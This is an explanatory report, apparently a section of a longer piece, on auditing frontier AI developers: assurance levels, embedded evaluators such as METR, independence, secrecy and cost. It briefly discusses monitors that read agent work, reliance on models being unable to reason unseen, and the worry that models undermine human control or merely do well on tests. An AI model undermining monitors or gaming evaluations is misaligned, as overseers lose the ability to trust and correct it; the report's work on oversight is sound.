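### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell how much to rely on a result. These levels are unrelated to Epoch AI's automation levels.

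AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires them to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. Auditors at higher levels assume less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

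A low-level audit of Anthropic's automation index might check the method and the arithmetic on records that the company selected. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would choose which records to sample and compare them with the bills. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to show that no substantial amount of research had taken place outside the records, which is far harder than checking the records.

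Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding that monitors cover 99% of agent work might lapse when staff move to a new platform. Periodic audits would cover slow-moving matters such as governance, and automated checks would track settings that change daily. Serious incidents and new releases would prompt extra reviews.

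The auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that already evaluate AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They could gain from more demand for audits, but they also know better than most people what evaluators cannot currently see.

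METR's Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the May study, doubts that the field is ready for audits of risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that outsiders can argue about what it shows.

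Her objection is strong against an audit that certifies a risk as "very low", but much weaker against checks of headcount, computing use or the share of agent work that monitors read, because an auditor can compare those figures with records. A sensible audit would report the two kinds of conclusion separately, so that readers don't mistake a correct count of monitored sessions for proof that the monitors work.

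### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, which calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how that evaluation should work.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. On 15 October, it announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors.

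UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Evaluators | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and others | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | None named | More information | No permission needed |
| Highest | METR only, as of October | Close to an employee's | No permission needed, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories |

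For METR, those categories include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the same categories limit what staff may share with the METR team.

The limit on architecture could matter a good deal. In May, METR's confidence in monitoring depended on knowing that the companies' best models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. This is a fact about architecture, and a new design could change it. Anthropic could tell METR whether it was still true and keep the rest of the design secret.

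What Accenture may publish is less clear. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to it. If that applies to Faculty, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, then Faculty has weaker rights than METR.

OpenAI moved more slowly. It promised in September that assessors would have "editorial independence", but in an October post that CNBC quotes, it said it was still finalising contracts and would announce details in the coming weeks. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

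METR's November assessment of Anthropic appeared after these pledges but did not result from them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in the statement ETV Bharat reproduces that the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The assessment is still the best guide to what an outsider with deep access can learn and then tell the public.

### Independence, secrecy and cost

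Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to Infobae's account of the same announcement, they should also be financially and operationally independent of it. METR fits this description fairly well because it relies on donations. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

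Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work and that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fee, but a harsh report could still damage the joint business. Accenture would not meet the standard proposed in an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

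Evaluators who take no money from a company still depend on it for access. METR and Redwood received a fuller set of transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only on the last of three visits to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reports that both groups stood by their findings but acknowledged that their report was influenced by a worry that it might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator who needs another invitation has a reason to soften criticism. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

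Protecting secrets can also make evaluators less effective. Reuters says the companies and evaluators discussed measures including having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but an employee will say less to an evaluator when a colleague representing management is in the room, and an evaluator who sees only one company cannot compare its monitoring with anyone else's. Brundage and colleagues suggest narrower protections, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality.

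A right to publish is less valuable if the company can remove the evidence. The report that METR submitted to Anthropic in the autumn was about 100 pages long before redactions. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

The lack of a veto still mattered. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR published its view that the company's August risk report understated how much progress was accelerating. A company with a veto might well have blocked that statement. When evidence has to stay secret, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator could also read the report and state publicly whether its conclusions follow from the evidence.

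These studies cost little by the industry's standards. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating that work twice a year at five developers would take 275 person-weeks a year, or about six full-time people. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

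Qualified auditors are harder to find than money. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Redwood's Alex Mallen, who finds it very difficult to know whether test results are a good guide to a model outside the test settings. An auditor without Mallen's kind of experience could easily accept a reassuring result that means little. Developers also compete for the same experts, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, all developers could pay into a fund that an independent body uses to hire auditors, so that no company could choose a lenient auditor.

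### Checks that need no access

Outsiders can check whether a company's published figures are consistent with one another, or use them to derive a new figure, as Kwa did with researchers' uplift. If a company claimed a large uplift but reported little growth in code, computing use or results, outsiders would have good reason to ask for an explanation. These checks can expose contradictions, but figures can be consistent and still be false.

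Revenue is another public signal, because customers usually pay more for better models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in the part of 2026 he covers. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Such a shift can raise the combined growth rate even if neither company is growing faster than before.

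Two companies' combined revenue can grow faster each year even if neither company's growth rate rises, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. An outsider should therefore examine each company separately. Even then, a price rise or a large new supply of chips could increase a company's revenue without any change in how it does its research.

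Benchmark scores for public models are more direct evidence, since they show how fast the products of the research improve, but they leave out the unreleased models a company is using to build the next ones. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below what METR estimated with access to the scores of unreleased models. A company could make the public estimate much better without giving outsiders access by publishing the benchmark scores of its best internal model every three months, with the date staff began using it.
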